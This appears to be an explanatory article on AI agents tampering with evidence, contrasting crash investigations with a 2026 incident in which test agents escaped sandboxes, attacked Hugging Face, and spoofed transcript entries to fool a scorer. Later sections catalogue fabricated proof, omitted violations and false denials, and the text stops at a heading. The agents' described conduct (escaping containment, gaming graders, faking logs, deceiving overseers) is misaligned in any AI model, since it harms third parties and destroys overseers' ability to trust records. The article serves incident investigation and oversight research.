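# Evidence tampering by AI systems under investigation

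## What takes the place of wreckage when an AI system fails?

An AI system tampers with evidence when it alters, fabricates or conceals material that people would use to find out what it did. The problem arises mostly with agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent might search a file store, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The developer's record of the run, called the transcript, contains the model's reasoning and its tool calls. A tool call is one command that the agent issues to a program, together with the output that comes back. When agents do damage, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the transcript is the obvious first place to look, but the agents under investigation wrote much of it.

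Air crash investigators rarely have this difficulty. People who hope to learn from early AI failures before worse ones happen often look to aviation, so it helps to understand what makes crash evidence trustworthy and where it has been insufficient.

### Why crash evidence is hard to fake

A crash leaves metal that bent, burned or tore according to the forces on it. The metal has no goals and gains nothing from one finding over another. Anyone trying to fake the wreckage would have to match every fracture and scorch mark to a false story before the investigators arrived.

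Airliners also carry two recorders. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds, and the flight data recorder stores readings such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. Manufacturers seal the memory of both in housings that can survive impact, fire and deep water, and the crew cannot edit stored data in flight. But the housings protect only data already stored, and both recorders stop recording if they lose electrical power.

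### SilkAir 185: two recorders that stopped early

On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people aboard. According to the final Indonesian report, the National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Report SilkAir Flight MI 185* (2000), the voice recorder stopped at 09:05:15.6 UTC, the data recorder stopped 6 minutes and 18 seconds later, and the aircraft left its cruising height about 35 seconds after that.

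The committee did not determine why the recorders stopped. The manufacturer examined the voice recorder and found that it worked, and the recording ended the way it would after an ordinary loss of power. The electrical bus (the shared supply line) had not failed, because it also fed the data recorder, which kept running. A short circuit or an overload would have tripped the circuit breaker with a pop that the microphone would have picked up, but the tape had no such sound. The remaining explanations were a broken wire or a person pulling the breaker by hand. Investigators could not rule out either one, because cockpit noise drowned out the sound of a manual pull in tests, and divers had recovered too little wiring to exclude a break.

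Flight Safety Foundation's *Official Report Provides No Conclusions About Cause of SilkAir B-737's Fatal Plunge* (2001) recounts that the captain had pulled a voice recorder's circuit breaker in June 1997 to preserve a conversation with his first officer as evidence for a company inquiry. He reset the breaker before take-off. SilkAir removed him from his post as an instructor. The episode shows that he knew how to stop the recorder, but not who or what stopped it in December.

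Because both recorders had stopped, the investigators examined the jackscrew, a threaded shaft that trims the aircraft nose-up or nose-down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The data recorder's last reading put the stabiliser at 4.58 units, a nose-up setting. The jackscrew recovered from the river bed was at 2.5 units, as far nose-down as the pilots' electric trim switches can drive it, so something had moved it after the recording ended. Other parts were less useful, since wreckage can also mislead investigators by accident. Two mechanically linked actuators for the ailerons (the surfaces that roll the aircraft) were found in contradictory positions, and an impact can shift a piston of that type.

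In the simulations that came next, moving the trim from 4.5 to 2.5 units, with no other input, took a 737 from 35,000 to 19,500 feet in 83 seconds. Jakarta's radar, which kept recording after both of the aircraft's recorders had stopped, showed that the real descent took 32 seconds. No single failure of the flight controls reproduced the radar points, but a change of trim combined with a roll input did, "among other possibilities".

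The US National Transportation Safety Board, which took part in the investigation, concluded that intentional pilot action could explain the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the board found that the flight path was consistent with sustained manual nose-down inputs, that someone had intentionally disconnected the voice recorder, that the crew could have recovered the aircraft but did not try, and that the captain more likely made the inputs than the first officer. The Indonesian committee rejected these conclusions as unsupported by the facts.

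The National Transportation Safety Committee printed the American objections with its own replies, and the two sides hardly differ on the measurements. The Americans wrote that pilot input had moved the trim; the committee replied that no evidence established this. The Americans argued that the shared bus had not failed when the data recorder stopped, since a radar transponder on the same bus kept transmitting. The committee answered that the aircraft had two transponders on different buses and nobody could confirm which one the crew had selected. It added that simulators cannot fully reproduce flight outside the normal range, and that with only 73 per cent of the wreckage recovered, by weight, a mechanical fault remained possible. An interim Indonesian report of August 1999 had gone a little further, saying that the trim setting "could indicate a manual input from the cockpit", as Jeziorski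 reported for FlightGlobal.

The American interpretation seems to fit more of the evidence, since it explains both why two working recorders stopped separately and why the stabiliser was at the limit of the pilots' switches. But it depends on ruling out other causes, which is hard to do reliably when a quarter of the aircraft is missing. If someone did cut the recorders, that person did not have to forge anything, because the gap in the recordings was enough to keep two competent agencies from agreeing.

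### MH370: a log kept on the ground

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people aboard. Searchers have recovered some drifting debris but neither flight recorder, and the international team that Malaysia appointed wrote in its 2018 *Safety Investigation Report MH370 (9M-MRO)* that "a significant lack of evidence" limited its work. The automatic data link that sent the aircraft's position to the airline had also stopped transmitting. The team offered two hypotheses for this, a failure of the link or a deactivation, "intentional or unintentional", so interference is possible but unproven.

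What survived was a log at a satellite ground station in Perth, Australia. Ashton, Bruce and colleagues (2014), in *The Search for MH370*, explain how they and others at Inmarsat, the satellite operator, used it. After air traffic control lost contact at 17:22 UTC, the aircraft's satellite terminal went on exchanging short housekeeping messages with the ground. If a terminal sent nothing for an hour, the network asked it whether it was still connected, and the terminal answered. These answers carried no position. The ground station did store how late each one arrived within its time slot, and that delay depends on how far the signal had to travel:

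distance from satellite to aircraft = c × (delay − bias) / 2 − distance from satellite to ground station

Here c is the speed of light and the bias is a fixed delay in the equipment. The engineers calculated the bias from 17 messages the aircraft sent in the half hour before take-off, when its position was known. The distances were accurate to within 9 kilometres. Each distance puts the aircraft on a ring on the Earth's surface, and excluding the places it could not have reached in time shortens the ring to an arc. Small shifts in the frequency of the signals fit a southern route better than a northern one. From this the engineers concluded that the aircraft had kept operating for about seven hours after contact ended, and the search moved to the southern Indian Ocean.

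The log also suggests that something happened to the terminal, which sent a new log-on request at 18:25, more than an hour after the last transponder and cockpit radio transmissions. FlightGlobal reported that Australian investigators considered this unusual in cruising flight and listed an interruption of the terminal's power among the few possible explanations. A person aboard could perhaps have switched the terminal off, but could not have altered what the station in Perth had already stored. Outsiders can check the figures because ATSB (2017), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's page on the log, reproduces the data that Malaysia released in 2014 and adds two messages from the departure gate.

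The log still has serious limits, since it shows an arc but not the point of impact or the cause. Inmarsat's ground stations began storing the timing value only after the loss of Air France 447 in 2009. Five years earlier, the same flight would have left much less to work with. The wreckage is still missing. According to KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up* (2026), the latest search covered about 7,571 square kilometres of sea floor up to January 2026 and confirmed nothing. In June, ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reported that Malaysia had since extended the search contract by a year.

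### Four kinds of evidence and three questions

These two cases involve four kinds of evidence. A physical trace is a lasting change that an event leaves, such as the position of the jackscrew. A record is something an instrument or person sets down at the time, such as the radar plot or the satellite log. Testimony is a person's account, such as the statements of the SilkAir pilots' families and colleagues that both men had been behaving normally. A re-enactment repeats the event under controlled conditions, as the simulator runs did.

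Investigators can decide how far to trust any of this evidence partly by asking who made it, who can change it, and whether its source knows about the investigation.

The jackscrew does well on all three. The dive set its position, the river mud held it there, and a steel shaft cannot react to an inquiry. The radar plot and the satellite log do about as well, because each is an independent record, made and held by a party or machine that nobody aboard controlled. The SilkAir voice recorder does worse, because people in the cockpit could stop it, though they could not rewrite it. Testimony does worst, since the witness makes it, can revise it at any moment, and gives it because there is an inquiry. A re-enactment is a mixed case, because investigators control it and the result does not affect the simulator, but its value depends on how closely it resembles the original event, and the Indonesian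 committee doubted that resemblance.

### The AI counterparts

The same questions apply to what an AI failure leaves behind. In the table, "model weights" are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how a model turns an input into an output. The "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

| Evidence | Kind | Who made it? | Who can change it? | Does its source know of the inquiry? |
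|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model weights | Trace | The developer's training process | The developer, or anyone else who can write to the storage | No |
| Logs on machines the agent used | Record | Software on those machines | Whoever controls the machines, at times the agent | The software does not; an agent able to edit the log might |
| Chain of thought | Testimony, preserved in a record | The model, during the run | The model while writing; afterwards, whoever can edit the transcript | Possibly |
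| Self-reports | Testimony | The model, in reply to questions | The model, with every new answer | Usually, because the questions give it away |
| Third-party records | Record | Another organisation's systems | That organisation | No |
| Re-runs | Re-enactment | Investigators and the model together | Investigators set the conditions; the model supplies the behaviour | Possibly, if the model recognises a test |

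The first row and the fourth are easy to confuse because both concern "the model". A stored copy of the weights is a file that stays the same whether or not anyone is investigating, and two laboratories that examine it will see identical numbers. If investigators load those weights and ask the model why it deleted a database, the answer is testimony, however faithfully the weights were preserved. It is new text, produced in response to the question by a system that can take into account who seems to be asking and why.

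Unlike the jackscrew, which moved during the accident, an agent's weights ordinarily stay fixed throughout a run, so they hold no record of what happened in it. They are more like the design and condition of the aircraft before take-off. The evidence of the event itself is in the files the agent changed, the messages it sent and the transcript. If nobody kept those, investigators can't recover them from even a perfect copy of the weights.

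People tend to confuse two issues with the chain of thought. One is whether the transcript preserves the words the model wrote. The other is faithfulness, meaning how far those words reflect what determined the answer or action. The same distinction applies to the SilkAir tape. In its last seconds, the captain announced that he was going back to the cabin. The recording is good evidence that he said this, but investigators found no indication that he ever left the cockpit.

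### Error, reward hacking and strategic deception

A false statement in a transcript is not necessarily a lie. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a faulty program. An automatic scorer then runs twenty tests on the result to decide whether the agent has passed.

The agent makes an error if it tests the wrong copy of the program and reports that the repair works. The report is false, but the agent is not trying to mislead anyone. Reward hacking means getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, the agent leaves the fault in place and writes code that returns the expected answer to each of the twenty tests. It may describe this openly in its chain of thought. Strategic deception means misleading others because doing so serves a goal. For example, the agent writes the same code but tells the reviewer that it found and repaired the underlying fault,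 so that the reviewer will accept the work.

All three runs could end with the message "the program is fixed", so an investigator cannot tell them apart from that message alone. An agent that made an error has no reason to touch the logs, and an ordinary transcript will probably show which copy it tested. Reward hacking can damage evidence as a side effect, for instance when the agent alters a file that the scorer reads and investigators later need. With strategic deception, the agent may have set out to mislead the person reading the evidence, so the investigator has to look for records that the agent could not write to.

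## What did the July 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents find?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During the same week, many of these agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own runs, and some succeeded on a small scale.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the falsified transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

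### From a shared software store to Hugging Face

OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a target program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI reported that 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any model in its own tests, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

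Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without open internet access, so the agents should not have been able to communicate with each other. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store called Artifactory from which agents could install software packages. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run left a note there on 12 May asking any other agent that had a certain file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

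On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

By the afternoon of 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Late that evening an agent called PHASEONE10841 started what became the main message board, after concluding that it could not solve its task in the intended way. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. The next morning, about ten hours after starting the board, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call this new agent PHASEONE[big],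 because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, who often delegated the work further. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this collaboration. On 10 July an agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents extracted files from a Hugging Face server and then, at about 16:00 UTC, ran their own commands on one. About 700 agents took part. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. At around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but do not know which. Hugging Face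 locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI wrote to the company the next day as a worried customer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only about a week after the break-in. An alarm on 19 July that looked unrelated led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their separate inquiries.

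### What the investigators had to work with

OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on terms on 29 July. They planned for two days on site, and OpenAI later invited the team back for two more visits of two days each. By the end, the team had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. They had also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

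About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The team could not question HPIM because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so the team left most of the reading to analysis agents, which made mistakes.

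OpenAI provided the evidence in stages, and the findings changed as more arrived. During the investigators' first visit, it provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because the broader set would have taken substantial extra time. In their draft of 7 August, the investigators warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then ran its own check, estimated that the existing transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a nearly complete set.

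The investigators discovered only on that last visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, the most important tampering in the case would probably have been missing from the published report.

### What the agents falsified

The falsified parts were spoofed tool calls, which are transcript entries whose command or output does not match what the computer actually ran. Normally the computer produces the output, so a reader can use it to check the agent's claims. A spoofed call cannot be used this way because the agent wrote the output itself.

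The agents got better at spoofing over two days. The first method to spread, on the afternoon of 9 July, could only add false text in front of a command's real output. At least 30 agents had used some form of spoofing by the end of that day. Early on 11 July an agent announced a way to suppress the real output. Later that morning agents found ways to replace the command too, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The inventors packaged their methods and posted them to the board, and other agents tried them.

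At least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7 per cent, contain clear evidence of spoofing. In one of them the agent appears to run a command that should print the word "REAL" and then pause. The transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead, and there was no pause. In another test the visible command should have created a file, but no file appeared. Every successful spoof the investigators found was a small trial of this sort, and easy to spot. They also looked for subtler spoofs and for transcripts in which an agent had faked a long series of calls for some further purpose, but found neither.

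The trick altered portions of roughly 7 per cent of transcripts, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reported. The figure is easy to misread because the article listed it under a heading about the agents trying to cover their tracks. The altered portions were rehearsals and, as far as anyone has found, hid nothing of importance. The count of 96 rehearsals is probably too low, since the automated search missed some known cases, including the tests that PHASEONE10841 ran on itself.

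Spoofing also had limits that help an investigator. An agent had to prepare a spoof with actions that its transcript recorded, and it could not receive any output that the transcript did not show. Someone reading from the beginning could therefore see the preparations and know where entries might start to be false, but could not recover the real commands from the transcript alone.

An experiment that went wrong could leave the agent running it unable to make any more tool calls. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to abandon a test after the agents that had volunteered to run it went silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the test was the cause.

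Many more agents were interested in tampering than managed it. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset, which would be well over 200, clearly expressed an interest in altering their transcripts. An AI model classified the agents and seems to have applied a narrow standard. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, and came out at around 50 per cent. The difference comes mostly from the definitions, so neither figure is a precise measurement.

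### What the agents failed to change

A spoof falsifies an entry as the transcript records it, but many agents wanted to remove existing entries, which was harder. They could reach some logs of their own actions inside their containers (the software packages in which they ran), and they commonly edited or deleted these. This did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different mechanism. The agents generally realized this. One described the logs it could reach as "Not source of truth", and another deleted its files anyway in case it helped.

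Containers occasionally reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's own memory. One agent considered causing a reset on purpose to get a clean transcript. Others spent days trying to predict or trigger resets and failed repeatedly. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, and they found no other successful edit of existing transcript entries up to that date.

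The message board seems to have survived as well. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages on it, but none of the attempts in the transcripts worked. However, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Within hours, 19 agents had begun to attach cryptographic signatures to some of their messages so that others could check that the same sender had written them. They signed 429 messages in total. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could trace almost any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so they did not have to rely on the names.

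### A check that did not exist

The agents consistently wrote in their chains of thought that they did all this because they wanted to get past the scorer. When this section says that the agents wanted or believed something, it means that they wrote so in their reasoning and acted accordingly.

The agents had little trouble getting the flags. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags, which would let any agent work out the right answer without breaking into anything. Another agent confirmed that this worked. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that it took four hours to reach a universal cheat, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary he posted the day after the full report and under the same title.

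The agents did not dare to use it. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability. They believed that an agent that had even seen a flag by the wrong route would fail, because the flag would appear too early in its transcript. They called such an agent "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look. PHASEONE[big] was itself poisoned, and more than 15 per cent of its assignments dealt with manipulating transcripts, a larger share than on the board as a whole.

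A poisoned agent needed to create a believable record of an honest success and remove the record of having seen the flag. Spoofed tool calls might have provided the believable record, for example by showing a plausible but useless attack that seemed to produce the right flag. But they couldn't remove the existing record, which is why so many agents kept returning to the logs.

OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Nothing read the transcripts for scoring, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out in the first few hours. The agents did most of their tampering research, and took part in the attack on Hugging Face, to get around an inspection that was never going to happen. This is bad news for investigators because the agents' only sign of an inspection was a published paper, and expecting one was enough to make them start working on the evidence.

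The agents thought much less about human readers. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about manipulating transcripts always had the automated scorer in mind. They also often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but searches for attempts to deceive people found only rare, weak examples. In one of the clearest, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as routine diagnostics. Another agent considered withholding a method from the board, apparently in case wide use led someone to patch the hole. The agents did not try to doctor their chains of thought.

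OpenAI reached the same conclusion in its own review, finding little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This is some reassurance about the agents' aims, but a false entry written for a grading program will also mislead a person who reads the same transcript. In the terms introduced earlier, the agents had moved from reward hacking to preparing strategic deception, with a program as the intended target. The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did.

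### What could have escaped notice

Most of the transcripts have small pieces missing, either because a container reset erased them or because the transcript breaks off early. The investigators traced a sample of board messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, with 3 or 4 per cent lost to resets. The losses from resets are not random, because an agent that triggered a reset on purpose would have erased the record of doing so. The evidence that no agent did this therefore comes mainly from the agents' complaints on the board, where messages survived the resets.

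Subtle spoofing is a similar problem, because a good spoof is designed to be hard to see in a transcript. The investigators found only obvious ones. They doubt that they missed any large-scale spoofing, partly because they found no attempts of middling quality, but they don't rule it out.

The times of events are also uncertain. The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The team estimated those times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance in a web server's reply. Where they could test the method, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the team's estimates were within a few minutes of them. This is accurate enough to put the main events in order, but errors matter more for claims about which agent invented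 a technique first. The investigators mention faulty timing as one possible explanation for some early spoofs that no other agent seemed to copy.

Another uncertainty is whether agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights on the cluster of machines that hosted the board, which probably made it feasible to edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone made changes that matter, since the agents had little reason to do so. But they could not check, because they did not see the transcripts of the agents that held those rights.

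### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, from April to 20 July, and much of what it adds happened after 13 July, the outside investigation's cut-off date. On 19 July, agents broke out of the container that held the software store and took control of the machine it ran on. They then moved through OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The agents had more power over OpenAI's systems that day than at any time in the period the outside investigation examined, but OpenAI does not report that any of them tampered with its monitoring records.

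The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the exercises. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Their evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, which tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Agents could receive more than one tag. When asked to pick a single main motive, the analysis agent chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives often overlapped, because records of other attempts could reveal how the scorer behaved. Still, METR and Redwood's explanation seems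 more likely, because agents that could already work out every flag had little need to steal one.

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ more seriously over the tampering itself. OpenAI confirms that the models sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues counted 96 transcripts with false entries among those OpenAI had supplied as unredacted records of the runs. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI means only that nobody changed an entry after it was stored. But OpenAI does not say which logs it means. Until it does, the outside investigators' finding deserves more weight, because they say which records they examined, how many were affected and what a false entry looks like.

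The two accounts also differ in smaller ways. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that searched for Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found two that worked. OpenAI counts 14 for what appears to be the same event, though the times given differ by about a minute. Both teams had access to the same company's records, and the discrepancy does not change the overall story.

Only OpenAI's account covers the origins of the behaviour, because the outsiders' remit did not include them. OpenAI reviewed past training runs that fed into HPIM and found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased as training went on. In some cases the model had earned a reward for these behaviours. Forlini noted that OpenAI left out, among other things, the prompt it gave the agents, any code, and the examples of real messages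 that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

### The dispute over access and redaction

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July on the grounds that agents first gained administrator rights over the store at the start and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face at the end. Nearly all the transcripts the team saw were from 7 July or later, and only one was from before the store was rebuilt. The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-ins, and whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

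OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. It withheld some details of how HPIM was trained and how container resets work. It also commented on successive drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, which may be why the two documents contradict each other about the logs without either one mentioning it.

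As the authors' one safeguard, OpenAI had agreed to let them put a statement at the front of the report saying whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge. The published statement says it had not. Readers have to trust the authors' judgement of what was important, but OpenAI could not have cut a major finding without some hint of it in the statement.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew while drafting that such a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say that this affected their judgement calls about wording and redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also credit OpenAI with bringing them in while its own inquiry was still going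 on and with supplying more data when asked. Greenblatt called the sharing of transcripts and staff time "an excellent precedent".

Critics accept that the authors did good work but object to calling it independent. They say no other industry would use that word for a report that the company under investigation could edit. They argue that an investigator who hopes to return for the next incident has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever the contract says about payment, and that OpenAI gets public credit for inviting scrutiny while deciding how far it goes. Some want outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and want the law to require this for serious enough incidents. Others complained mainly about the size of the team and the dates, and asked why nobody from outside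 had examined the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Both sides can cite the history of the inquiry. OpenAI widened access twice when it could have stopped, which led directly to the discovery of the spoofed tool calls. But the discovery therefore depended on the company's willingness to continue.

The choice of dates probably limited the investigation of tampering more than the redactions did. The findings about spoofed tool calls remained in some detail after the redactions, with numbers and examples, and they are unflattering to OpenAI. But the outside investigators had no transcripts with which to check OpenAI's account of the days after 13 July, when agents had the widest control over the systems that kept the records.

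## Do other AI systems fake evidence or deny what they did?

The false transcript entries of July 2026 were rehearsals aimed at a grading program. Other AI systems have given false evidence to the people they were working for. They have fabricated proof of success, left violations out of their reports, denied them when asked, and removed the traces. Investigators need different evidence to detect each of these. For example, they can expose a fake screenshot by opening the real website, but they can't check for a removed log entry unless a copy survives elsewhere.

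Many of the known cases are in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR began the catalogue for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In 25 of the incidents, the agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

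### Fabricated proof

One agent in METR's report, assigned work on a web application, built a mock application and submitted a screenshot of it as proof of work on the real one. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, describes this as one of the report's most striking examples. Checking the image for signs of editing would not have exposed the deception, because the screenshot was genuine and only the agent's claim about what it showed was false.

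Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic has released only to selected partners, did something closer to planting evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that when asked to find security flaws in a program, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they had already been there. It did this only inside a sandbox, and Anthropic never saw it try the same with software in actual use. Comparing the program with a copy saved before the model started would reveal the inserted flaws.

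A third example comes from research work inside OpenAI. The company's system card for the GPT-5.6 models describes GPT-5.6 Sol updating a research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when the model knew that it had not. After someone challenged the claim, the model checked and found that the script assigned the known target value, and that the calculation named in the draft had never produced it. Only someone who read the script could have seen this. OpenAI says the absolute rate of such behaviour is low, and suspects that it comes partly from the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings.

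### Leaving out the violation

An agent can hide what it did by not mentioning it, without fabricating anything. In one internal session, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. Anthropic thinks this part was an accident. The model then submitted the leaked figure without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

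An earlier passage of the same system card seems to describe the same session differently. In that passage, the model tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer, and reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. The model hid the leak in both descriptions, but it is unclear whether they match on whether it submitted the leaked number. Even when the developer has the full transcript, a short summary of such a case can omit details that an investigator would want.

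The final answer alone would not have raised suspicion. The evidence was in the search results and written reasoning preserved in the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar gap in GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade outlet Forkast reported that the model often played down or omitted its cheating in summaries for the user while calling it cheating in its chain of thought. In 76 per cent of the continuations in which it was actively sabotaging the work, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. This figure covers only runs in which sabotage was already happening, so it does not measure how often the model sabotages its users' work.

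### False answers afterwards

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted his live database. It admitted the deletion but told him that rolling back the database would not restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

The agent's claim about recovery may well have been an error, since a language model can easily state things confidently about a system it has not checked. Lemkin would have lost recoverable data if he had believed the claim, whatever its cause. People responding to an incident often need to know what they can still save before they know what happened, and it is tempting to ask the agent that did the damage because it answers immediately.

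The best-known experiment on denial appears in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, published in December 2024 by Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They gave several models six artificial tasks, each with a goal and an environment in which deceiving the model's developers or users would help achieve it. Some versions included an instruction to achieve the goal at all costs. When OpenAI's o1 had behaved deceptively, the researchers asked it follow-up questions about what it had done, and it kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers.

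That figure is dated, because o1 is several generations old. It also measures what o1 did after it had deceived someone in a situation that rewarded deception, not how often it deceived people in ordinary use. Later work suggested that developers can train away much of the initial deception. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reported on a joint study in which OpenAI and Apollo trained two of o1's successors, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task, fell roughly 30-fold.

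The newest comparable test is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo gave the model a simulated research project on the welfare of AI systems and checked whether it falsified the data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in a further 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the systems being studied.

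The results show that Astra had something to confess much less often than Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, though, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. OpenAI doesn't report how often this happened, so we can't tell whether Astra is more likely than o1 was to confess when it has something to confess.

Denials in real use are harder to find in published material. Anthropic describes one by an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to take only read-only actions, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on a code-sharing site. It tried to run a command that would have posted the comment, and labeled the command a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model claimed the attempt was an accident. That excuse is hard to believe because the model had written a false description of the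 command before anyone questioned it.

Anthropic counts this case and the planted security flaws as "clearly dishonest behaviors". Its automated monitoring of internal use found such behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of the model's individual outputs. All the clear cases came from earlier versions of the model.

### Removing traces

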